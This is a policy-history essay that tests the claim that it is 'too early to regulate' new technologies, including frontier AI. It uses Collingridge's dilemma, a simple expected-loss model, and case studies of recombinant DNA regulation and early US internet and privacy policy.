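# Is it too early to regulate? The track record of a claim about new technologies, from genetic engineering to frontier AI

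## The claim that it is too early to regulate, and how to test it

The too-early claim is that a technology is too new, too little understood or too commercially fragile for binding rules now. Companies, officials and scientists have made this claim about genetic engineering, the commercial internet, private spaceflight, social media, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Someone who makes it accepts, at least in principle, that rules may come once people understand the technology better.

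In October 2023, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that calls to regulate AI were premature and that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive", as PYMNTS reported in *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. According to Gizmodo, he also compared regulating AI at that point to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

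### Four versions of the claim

The airline comparison packs several arguments into one image. They come apart when one asks what would have to change before each stopped applying.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the harms were unproven. Ahead of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, he called public fear of AI a "moral panic" like earlier fears of video games and the bicycle, Fortune (2023) reported. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) offers a history that fits this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*. He describes a cycle in which people greet a technology with wonder, then fear it, then legislate, and he finds it in the reception of the printing press, comic books, radio and video games. Anyone who argues that harms are unproven should drop the argument when evidence of harm appears, and so should say what evidence would be enough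 and who will collect it.

Another version of the claim is that rules will soon be outdated. Dickinson writes that legislators who move early end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) also warns that prescriptive mandates can freeze early assumptions into law. Dickinson adds that US agencies struggle to fix the resulting problems, because rulemaking involves so many procedural steps and legal risks that agencies avoid it. As long as a technology keeps changing, a detailed rule could always become outdated, so the argument bears on how to write the rule at least as much as on when.

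A third view is that young firms cannot afford to comply. Dickinson's example is a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social-media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, made a similar argument about AI, warning that premature rules could strengthen the dominance of the big technology companies, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Meta was not a young firm itself, but that does not make him wrong. The difficulty is again that the argument sets no point at which regulation stops being too early, because newer and smaller firms keep arriving as older ones grow. A legislature can also meet part of the worry at any time by exempting firms below a certain size.

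The remaining version of the claim is that technical standards do not exist yet, so a law would have nothing to refer to. LeCun told the BBC in 2023, in a remark carried by TechSpot, that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe because it had not been invented, and that human-level AI was in the same position. The objection has force against a law that demands a safety test no engineer knows how to run, but less against duties to report accidents or keep records, which need no settled design. In aviation, standards also developed while the technology was already in use. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) report in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the odds of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in the United States and Canada in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, and they give much of the credit to safety rules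 that regulators kept tightening. Engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades, so it is uncertain how much the rules contributed.

Dickinson's own position goes further than any of these. He thinks courts can govern new technologies about as well as old ones by applying the general law of fraud, contract and injury, and that special statutes should be rare at any time, not just early on.

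### Four predictions

To say "not yet" is to make predictions. Delay buys nothing unless the later decision is better informed than a decision today. Better information is no use to a legislature that can no longer act on it. Harm may build up in the interval, so the interval has to be affordable. And if a mistaken early rule did little damage, there would be little reason to hold off. The too-early claim therefore implies four things:

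1. Waiting brings the needed evidence.
2. Legislators can still pass rules later.
3. Harm in the meantime is small or repairable.
4. Early rules would do lasting damage.

We can check each of them against history, with varying precision. For the evidence, we compare what officials knew when they decided to wait with what they knew when the waiting ended. Only new knowledge that could change the decision counts. It also matters where that knowledge came from, because time alone does not produce data, and a company that holds the relevant records may have no duty to release them while no rule exists.

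Whether legislators can still act depends on later difficulty, meaning how hard it is to pass binding rules once someone has shown the need for them. Its signs are delay, weakened content, defeats in court and organised opposition, all of which leave written records. Delay is the weak point, because its length depends on when the historian decides the need became plain. Counting from the first warning, rather than from shortly before the law passed, turns a very short delay into a long one.

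The harm done before regulation can be measured by counting deaths, injuries and money lost, and then what the victims got back. A fraud whose victims are fully compensated does less lasting harm than a death. Some harms are hard to count because researchers still dispute whether the technology caused them.

Of the four predictions, lasting damage from early rules is the easiest to make and the hardest to check where everyone waited, so the evidence has to come from places that regulated early. In one case Chesterman gives in *When to Regulate AI*, the United States limited stem-cell research in 2001, and American researchers fell behind their counterparts abroad. Such a case supports the prediction only if the damage lasted. If the field recovers after legislators lift a bad rule, the rule was still a mistake, but it did not cause the lasting damage predicted.

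### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

The standard account of the timing problem is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the effects and can still change the technology. Early on they lack that knowledge, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

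Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they could not foresee polluted air or the trouble with lead in petrol. Chesterman recalls that a British Royal Commission studied the risks of motor vehicles in 1906 and thought the chief one was the dust they threw up, so a strict law passed that year might have targeted dust. This is good evidence for the too-early claim, which rests on early ignorance. But the claim also depends on control still being practical once the harm is plain, so it needs the other half of the dilemma, that established technologies are hard to control, to be weak.

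Entrenchment makes control harder over time, as investment, users, technical standards, court rulings and lobbying make a technology or a rule hard to change. Collingridge stressed interdependence, in which other technologies come to rely on the one in question, so changing it means changing them too. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, puts more weight on people. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) writes that as a technology spreads, groups with an interest in its continuing gather around it and resist control.

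Genus and Stirling point to further obstacles in Collingridge's work that later writers tend to pass over. Competition can narrow choice, because rivals who all expect the same technology to win work on refining it and stop exploring alternatives. Experts who work for the organisations behind a technology tend to be too optimistic about it, and secrecy shields them from criticism. Large projects such as nuclear power stations, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle had long lead times and high capital costs, which made mistakes slow and expensive to correct. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners forecast high demand to be on the safe side and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true.

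Rules can become entrenched in much the same way. A large firm that has already paid to comply with a rule may prefer to keep it because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, and an agency that wants to avoid the rulemaking process will leave an old rule unchanged.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, because he expected forecasting to fail for anything really new. He defined a decision as easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake costs little, and they can undo it quickly and cheaply. In practice, this means keeping several technical options open, preferring small units to very large ones, avoiding heavy fixed costs where the future is unclear, and continuing to monitor a technology after it has spread.

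Summaries of the dilemma often replace this advice with something else. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, offers experimental governance, in which regulators, developers and others test and adjust together from an early stage. That approach, like Collingridge's, at least aims to learn from error. The American Academy of Actuaries proposes the precautionary principle, under which innovators must show that a product will not cause harm before they release it, and calls it a "suitable antidote". Collingridge would have had trouble with that, because it requires innovators to know at the outset what he thought nobody could know that early.

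Collingridge's remedy also has problems. Croy points out that correctability costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the forecast Collingridge had ruled out. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible path may be reasonable. Croy makes the more modest suggestion that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean, and warn that his criteria, applied strictly, could stop new technologies altogether.

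The advice is quite usable for the timing of laws, though, because a law is also a decision that may need correcting. One way to make correction easy is a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Another is Parson's proposal for early controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn.

Parson also asked how severe the dilemma has been in practice, looking back over about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He is fairly optimistic. Control usually lags behind a new technology and then catches up, provided that the technology does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits substances whose effects chemists understand. Advocates of control often lose at first, but their case gets stronger as the activity grows and control methods improve. He adds that catching up is good enough only if nothing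 collapses irreversibly in the meantime. It was slower and more contentious where scientists had only just discovered the mechanism of harm, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. He also expects trouble with loosely bounded technologies that the public groups under a single name, including artificial intelligence.

### A small model of waiting

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how the four predictions interact.

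A legislature can pass a rule now or wait. Let p be the chance that the technology is harmful and C the loss from regulating a harmless one. Let h be the harm that a harmful technology does during the wait, H the later harm if no rule ever stops it, and q the chance that the legislature can still pass a rule after the wait. Assume for now that any rule in force works.

Acting now is a mistake only if the technology is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p)C. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is harmful, society suffers h for certain, and H as well whenever the later rule fails to arrive, which happens with probability 1 − q. Waiting is better when

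p[h + (1 − q)H] < (1 − p)C.

Take p = 0.2, C = 10, h = 10 and H = 100. Acting now has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the result depends on q:

| Chance of a later rule (q) | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 8 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 8 | 8 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | Act now |

In this example, the technology is four times as likely to be harmless as harmful, but waiting is still the worse choice if the chance of a later rule, q, is only 50%. People who fully agree about the danger can therefore disagree about when to regulate, because they disagree about q.

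The chance of a later rule, q, depends partly on the prediction about evidence. Suppose that waiting reveals the truth with probability 0.8, and that legislators who learn the truth act on it with probability 0.8. Both probabilities are high, but multiplying them gives a q of only 0.64, and waiting comes out worse, 9.2 to 8.

C is not fixed either, because legislators can sometimes repeal a mistaken rule. Suppose such a rule causes a loss of 2 before anyone recognises the mistake and another 8 if it stays in force. With no prospect of repeal, C is 10, as above. With an even chance of repeal, C falls to 6, the expected loss from acting now is 4.8, and waiting is better only if q exceeds 0.86. If repeal is certain, C is 2 and the expected loss from acting now is 1.6. Acting now is then better at every value of q, because waiting has an expected loss of at least 2 from the harm that occurs during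 the wait.

The model's assumption that an early rule will address the real harm favours early action. The law about dust would have done nothing about lead. Suppose that an early rule has an even chance of missing the real harm, and that a miss leaves the legislature in the same position as if it had waited. With C back at 10, the break-even value of q drops from 0.7 to 0.3. Someone who expects early rules to miss the real harm can therefore reasonably favour waiting, even if they doubt that a later rule will pass.

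The economics behind this comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers choices such as developing a natural area that can't later be restored. If better information is coming, keeping the area intact has a value beyond the ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits, because society can still act on the information when it arrives. A developer who ignores this value will build too readily. Economists have since applied similar models to AI.

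Both sides of the timing dispute can appeal to the result. The irreversible act in Arrow and Fisher's analysis was development, which suggests caution about letting a technology spread. Defenders of restraint reply that nobody will be able to remove the rule. We cannot tell from theory whether the technology's spread or the rule will be harder to undo in a given case. The historical cases can help, because they are evidence about q and about how often legislators repeal rules that turn out to be mistaken. They are much poorer evidence about p and H for a technology that does not resemble its predecessors.

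### Three traps in reading the record

When governments wait to regulate a technology and people get hurt, hearings, lawsuits and books follow. If nothing much goes wrong, there is no event to write about, so a collection of famous cases will make waiting look worse than it was. The results of early rules are also hard to see, because they include accidents that never happened and products that nobody built. Parson, for instance, counts civilian nuclear power as a success of risk management because the realised harm has been so far below what people feared in the 1970s, but he concedes that a few decades may be too short a period to judge. Carvão and colleagues describe how participants in the AI debate choose their precedents, with advocates of a hands-off approach citing the internet policy of the 1990s and advocates of precaution citing social media. One attempt to avoid relying on memorable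 or hand-picked cases is to count false alarms, meaning warnings that led to regulation of something later shown to be harmless.

Governments and scientists, as well as industry, claim that it is too early to regulate. Chesterman notes that in 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, a US government body, opposed sweeping rules for AI work. The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", a warning that Eguiluz and colleagues quote and disagree with. LeCun was speaking as a leading researcher as well as a Meta employee.

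Economists and companies don't fall neatly into opposing sides either. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects, in a statement that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published as *We Must Act Now* (2026). The economist John Cochrane criticised the statement, and when he discussed it on a Cato Institute podcast, the host asked whether politicians can ever steer an emerging technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were raising safety concerns while critics warned that regulation could stifle innovation, according to *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026). A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to check a claim carefully, but it doesn't determine whether the claim is right.

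The third trap is assuming that waiting made a technology harder to regulate. A country may hear the too-early claim, hold off, and later find the technology very hard to regulate for some other reason. Parson's review suggests one such reason. He found that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts delay and conflict better than a new technology does. Such a mechanism makes the harm look unproven at the start, which invites the too-early claim, and also gives opponents plenty to dispute later. A rich industry can also contribute to both, since it can pay for the early argument and the later resistance.

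To show that waiting made a technology harder to regulate, one has to identify something that arose in the meantime, such as a body of users, a court ruling or a trade association, and show that it obstructed legislators when they tried to act. One also has to establish whether the rule could have passed at the start. If a legislature would have voted the rule down in the first year, the legislature's failure to pass it in the tenth is weak evidence that waiting made regulating harder.

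## Genetic engineering, 1974 to the present

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from two sources, often two different species. A bacterium that takes in this DNA copies it each time the cell divides, and may also produce the substance the new gene codes for, such as human insulin.

Scientists imposed early limits on their own genetic engineering research, which makes the field a good place to look for the lasting damage that early rules are said to cause.

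### From the pause to the guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of this and what followed. Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and issued its rules for this kind of research, so he knew the events well but also had a stake in how they look.

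By 1973 a new enzyme had made splicing much easier, and researchers at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg chaired the committee, which in July 1974 called on scientists everywhere to join a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

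In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They had little evidence because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments they were thinking of restricting were the ones that would show whether the danger was real. But two British researchers, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to take in how unlikely it was that K-12 could become dangerous.

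The participants agreed to resume work, with precautions matched to the guessed risk of each experiment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, persuaded them to add biological containment, the use of microbes too weak to survive if they escape. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause and now wanted to end it without categorical restrictions.

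In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the agreement. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the most dangerous microbes. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used the standard K-12 strain. EK2 required strains so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests confirming that weakness. Work with mammalian DNA required stricter physical and biological containment than work with DNA from a harmless bacterium. The guidelines banned some experiments, including any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

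Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, explains that the rules were a condition of receiving a grant and at first bound only research that the NIH paid for. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants, and most companies chose to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, guidelines were attractive partly because the NIH could revise them more easily than formal regulations.

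Some towns did not want to leave the matter to the NIH. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Mayor Alfred Vellucci tried to stop the work at Harvard, warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory", as Time's *Doomsday* reported. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to postpone P3 experiments while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and allowed the research under standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones. Berkeley, Princeton and several other towns also passed rules, as did the states of Maryland and New York.

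### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Senator Edward Kennedy had disliked Asilomar from the start. He said the scientists there were making public policy and "making it in private". Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, quote the remark and count 14 bills on recombinant DNA between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978. Researchers most feared Kennedy's own 1977 bill. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, it would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

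In the spring of 1977 many scientists asked Congress for a uniform national law, because they were worried that every town would set different rules. By the summer their leading societies were fighting Kennedy's Senate bill, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University who led the opposition, said four years of experiments had shown that foreign DNA made host bacteria no more dangerous, and in some cases less. He also objected to the cost of a new bureaucracy and to a commission on which non-biologists would hold six of the eleven seats. He found most of a milder House bill acceptable, which left authority with the existing health department. A university lobbyist hoped for a delay so that the Senate bill could "fester awhile".

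Berg went further in September 1977, when he wrote several versions of a public letter and sent them to the microbiologist Daniel Nathans, another signatory of the 1974 appeal. In *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation (with edits by Daniel Nathans)* (Berg, 1977), he called the rush to legislate "unwarranted and unnecessary". He now thought the 1974 fear that *E. coli* would spread foreign genes had itself been premature. In one ending he proposed relying on existing laws against known hazards, and in another he proposed that a panel of lay people, scientists and officials study the question before Congress acted.

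Only the proposal for a panel amounts to a claim that it was too early to regulate. Halvorson and Berg mostly argued that the evidence had come in and the danger was smaller than they had feared. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had come closer to the too-early claim at Asilomar, when he worried that the scientists' tentative recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation".

The universities instead wanted federal rules to pre-empt local ones. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1978 that Harvard had supported a House bill for its strong federal standards, then withdrawn its support when an amendment weakened them. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Drug companies faced no binding federal rules on the research, and most followed the guidelines voluntarily.

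The voluntary system had lapses. In 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid. Nobody was hurt, but senators wanted to know why it had taken months for the university's safety committee to hear about it.

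Burke Zimmerman, who worked for the House health subcommittee, thought that no bill passed largely because of procedure. He wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that Congress, the White House, the NIH and most scientists all accepted the guidelines as the right safety standard and wanted them to cover everyone. The bills failed to reach the floor in 1977 because they contained so much administrative detail, and every detail attracted amendments. He proposed a short bill that would apply the guidelines to all laboratories for two years and then lapse, and Fredrickson endorsed it. But universities lobbied for strong pre-emption and environmental groups lobbied against it, and although the short bill got through committee in 1978, it never reached a vote of the full House. Kennedy's bill also stalled after committee.

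Zimmerman blamed vocal scientists for misunderstanding administrative law. That may be fair, but as a drafter of the legislation he had his own reasons to see it that way. Others point to the fading danger. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted that the bills were advancing just as some of the people who first raised the alarm had decided the work was safe. Spivak and colleagues add that the benefits were becoming obvious, since by 1978 bacteria could make human insulin. The organised opposition and the delay suggest that regulating became harder with time, but they are weak evidence that Congress had waited too long, because the case for a law was also getting weaker.

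### How the guidelines loosened

Meanwhile the NIH was relaxing its own rules. The main steps, as Johnson records them, were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Less demanding containment for many experiments; a standing procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments using K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for more hosts; fewer notices to the NIH |
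| July 1981 | Exemption for research using K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Advance review only for certain kinds of experiment |

The first relaxation took two and a half years, which seemed very long to the people waiting for it. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the US health secretary received a telegram that December, supposedly from the Vatican, announcing "Habemus regimen recombinatum".

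Officials changed their minds mostly because of evidence about K-12. Experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the strain cause epidemics. NIH scientists also tested the worst case. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli*, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria had not infected the animals. Berg's draft mentions another finding, that some DNA combinations researchers had thought were new could also arise in nature.

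From December 1978 anyone could propose a change to the guidelines. The NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, the committee debated it in public, and the director decided. The NIH also appointed 14 new members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. This process was quite close to what Collingridge recommended, which was to make decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. The committee did not always do what researchers asked. In 1981 Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, who had both attended Asilomar, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. After months of argument the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

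### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long objected that the scientists at Asilomar considered only how to do the experiments without accidents, and left out larger questions about commerce, ethics and who should decide. Berg chose the final guest list, and almost all the scientists worked in molecular biology or a closely related field. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The historian Sheldon Krimsky later listed faults in using the conference as a model for policy, including how the organisers picked participants, set the limits of debate and handled dissent.

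The scientists also acted out of self-interest. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* argues that participants restrained themselves partly to keep Congress from intervening, and quotes one who saw the agreed guidelines as "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". Fredrickson's account partly supports this. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers frightened the scientists with talk of lawsuits and labour inspectors, which made the scientists more determined to produce their own agreement.

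The charge that they ignored ethics is overstated. The National Academies' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology* says that participants debated ethical questions as well as legal liability. Krimsky himself conceded that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. Wider participation also might not have led to stricter rules. Anderson, one of the few participants who had dealt with epidemics, called the others "innocents abroad" and thought they were worrying about hazards that nobody had shown to exist. If more specialists in infectious disease had attended, the participants might have reached the conclusions of Falmouth two years earlier.

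The narrow range of expertise mattered more once engineered organisms were ready to leave the laboratory. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, had noticed that there were no ecologists with a global point of view. The 1976 guidelines prohibited releases, so they offered no guidance to people who later had to evaluate one.

### Field trials and the Coordinated Framework

In 1978 the NIH let its director allow exceptions to the ban on releases. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in 1982 to spray plants with "ice-minus" bacteria, from which they had deleted the gene for a protein around which frost forms. The NIH approved the trial. Opponents sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, and in 1984 a federal court blocked the trial because the NIH had not studied those effects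 adequately. An appeals court narrowed the ruling in 1985 but kept the trial on hold.

Congress held hearings and again passed no law. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which said existing laws were good enough and divided the work among three agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated engineered pesticides, the Food and Drug Administration regulated foods and drugs, and the Department of Agriculture regulated plants and plant pests. Where their powers overlapped, the framework named a lead agency. The agencies were to judge an organism by its characteristics, regardless of the method that had produced it, a principle the National Academy of Sciences endorsed in 1987.

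This saved years of legislative argument, but the old laws fitted the new products imperfectly. The National Academies' history describes early complaints that products could be treated differently depending on their intended use, and that a rule based on characteristics could cover conventionally bred organisms with a long record of safety. Congress's auditors reported in 1988 that ecological disruption was improbable but could be extremely severe, that the agencies had little experience of it, and that some exemptions lacked a scientific basis. More gaps appeared as techniques changed. The Department of Agriculture's powers over engineered plants rested largely on laws against plant pests. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass because the developer had used no DNA from a plant pest, a reason unrelated to whether the grass was risky.

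Even so, the agencies were functioning. By 1989 they had allowed more than 50 small releases, all of which they judged to be low-risk.

### Europe's harder rules

The European Community instead wrote new laws. In 1990 it adopted two directives, one on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms and one on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Under the second, whether breeders needed an authorisation depended on how they had produced the organism. This was early regulation, since no engineered crop was yet on sale in Europe.

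The rules tightened before they were relaxed. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Several national governments had said they would block approvals until there were stronger rules on labelling and tracing products through the food chain. The EU adopted a new directive on releases in 2001 and further laws on food, labelling and traceability in 2003. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006, after the halt had ended, that it had caused undue delay.

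Newer gene-editing techniques can alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, sometimes producing a plant that conventional breeding could also have produced. The European Commission notes that the 2001 legislation predates these methods, but in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the legislation covered them. Older methods that cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals kept their exemption, so a breeder making one precise change faced heavier regulation than a breeder making thousands of unknown changes.

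Undoing this took eight years. National governments asked for a study in 2019, the Commission published it in April 2021 and proposed a law in July 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) called the law the most radical change to the EU's GMO rules in three decades.

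The new regulation covers plants produced by targeted mutagenesis, which edits existing genes, or by cisgenesis, which adds genes from plants that can interbreed with the crop. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the regulation's two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. Once the authorities verify this, the plants are exempt from GMO law, but seed bags must carry a label. More heavily modified plants fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation, labelling and traceability, and member states can ban farmers from growing them. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

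As of December 2026, very little has changed for plant breeders. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then the old GMO rules govern these plants. The Commission also has to write secondary rules on how to verify and authorise them. The regulation does not relax the rules for plants carrying genes from unrelated species, which were the subject of the original dispute.

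The political dispute continues. Large seed companies had long sought a system based on the product, according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), while campaign groups see the change as back-door deregulation. The organic ban and the herbicide exclusion show that opponents could still keep substantial restrictions 36 years after the first directives.

### The four predictions

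**Waiting brings the needed evidence.** This was true in the United States, where specialists knew enough about K-12 to change the decision within about three years of the pause. But the evidence came from laboratories working under containment rules and from experts whom the scientists could have consulted sooner. The pause itself produced little evidence, because it stopped some of the relevant experiments. In Europe, the delay was not due to a lack of evidence. The principle of judging an organism by its characteristics had scientific backing in 1987, but European law accepted a limited version of it only in 2026.

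**Rules can still be passed later.** Congress never passed a law specific to recombinant DNA, but this is hard to call a failure because the original danger had receded. The ice-minus case is a better test because the environmental questions were still open. A court and three agencies handled it under statutes written for other purposes. Europe did pass binding laws 15 years after Asilomar, but its farmers had not yet come to depend on engineered crops, so this is weak evidence about regulating an established industry.

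**Harm meanwhile is small or repairable.** Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. The containment rules may explain this for the first few years. But most work with K-12 was exempt after 1981, and the feared epidemics still did not occur, which suggests that the danger from those experiments had been low all along. This record only partly supports waiting to regulate, because the work that looked riskiest was restricted while scientists learned how dangerous it was. Europe has strict rules on engineered crops, so its experience with them is poor evidence about whether waiting causes harm.

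**Early rules would do lasting damage.** The American guidelines slowed laboratories' work and cost them money, and some experiments had to wait for scarce high-containment space. But bacteria produced human insulin while the strict version was in force, and the NIH had lifted most of the burden within six years. European crop law supports the prediction much better. Its definitions covered techniques that did not exist when legislators wrote them, and breeders will have waited ten years after the court ruling for relief. Verfassungsblog describes the old requirements as "investment-choking". It is harder to say how much Europe lost, and many European consumers and organic farmers wanted the restrictions and would not count them as damage.

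The legal form of the rules explains part of the difference. The NIH director could change a guideline after a public meeting, while the EU needed a proposal from the Commission and then the agreement of Parliament and national governments. But the American rules that loosened easily also applied only to bacteria in laboratories, and the scientists they burdened had good access to the NIH. European crop rules applied to food and farmland, and many more people had reasons to defend them. When the NIH tried to permit a field trial, it ended up in court as well.

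## Online privacy and the commercial internet, 1996 to the present

Genetic engineering started under restrictions that American officials later loosened. With the commercial internet, officials began by leaving companies largely free to write their own rules, and promised to reconsider if that failed.

Privacy is a good test of the promise because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, repeatedly checked how well companies were doing. The money at stake was also growing, with spending on internet advertising rising from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, according to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000). Advertisers wanted to know as much as possible about the people who saw their advertisements.

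### Section 230

Congress did pass one lasting internet law at the start, but it was meant to protect online services. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but not the website.

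The law also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York court ruling that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service could reduce its risk of liability by never removing anything.

A federal appeals court soon read the protection broadly, ruling in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that America Online was not liable for anonymous posts even though the victim had told the company about them. The protection has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. Courts are still working out how the law applies to lawsuits over social media.

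Section 230's protection for companies that publish other people's words has no expiry date, and Congress did not present it as a way of waiting for more evidence. A later Congress that wanted to withdraw it would have to overcome opposition from companies that had grown up under it. But the protection does not cover a company's own conduct, such as selling its users' addresses, so Congress remained free to regulate privacy.

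### The 1997 Framework

In July 1997 the Clinton White House set out its policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It wanted the private sector to lead, and argued that because business models had to change quickly, attempts to regulate were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially if they referred to specific technologies.

The administration made the too-early claim most directly about electronic payments. It argued that policy "both timely and appropriate" would be hard to devise at this "early stage", when companies were still experimenting with electronic money and smart cards. For the near term, it preferred to monitor the experiments case by case, but it conceded that government might later have to keep payment systems sound, protect consumers or help law enforcement. This version of the claim is fairly careful because the administration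 gave reasons for acting later, though it did not explain how anyone would know that the early stage was over.

The administration wanted countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs on anything delivered through it, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Temporary bans on internet tariffs and on some internet taxes followed in 1998. But the administration did not apply its concern about vested interests to companies that collected personal data, although they too could come to depend on the practice and defend it.

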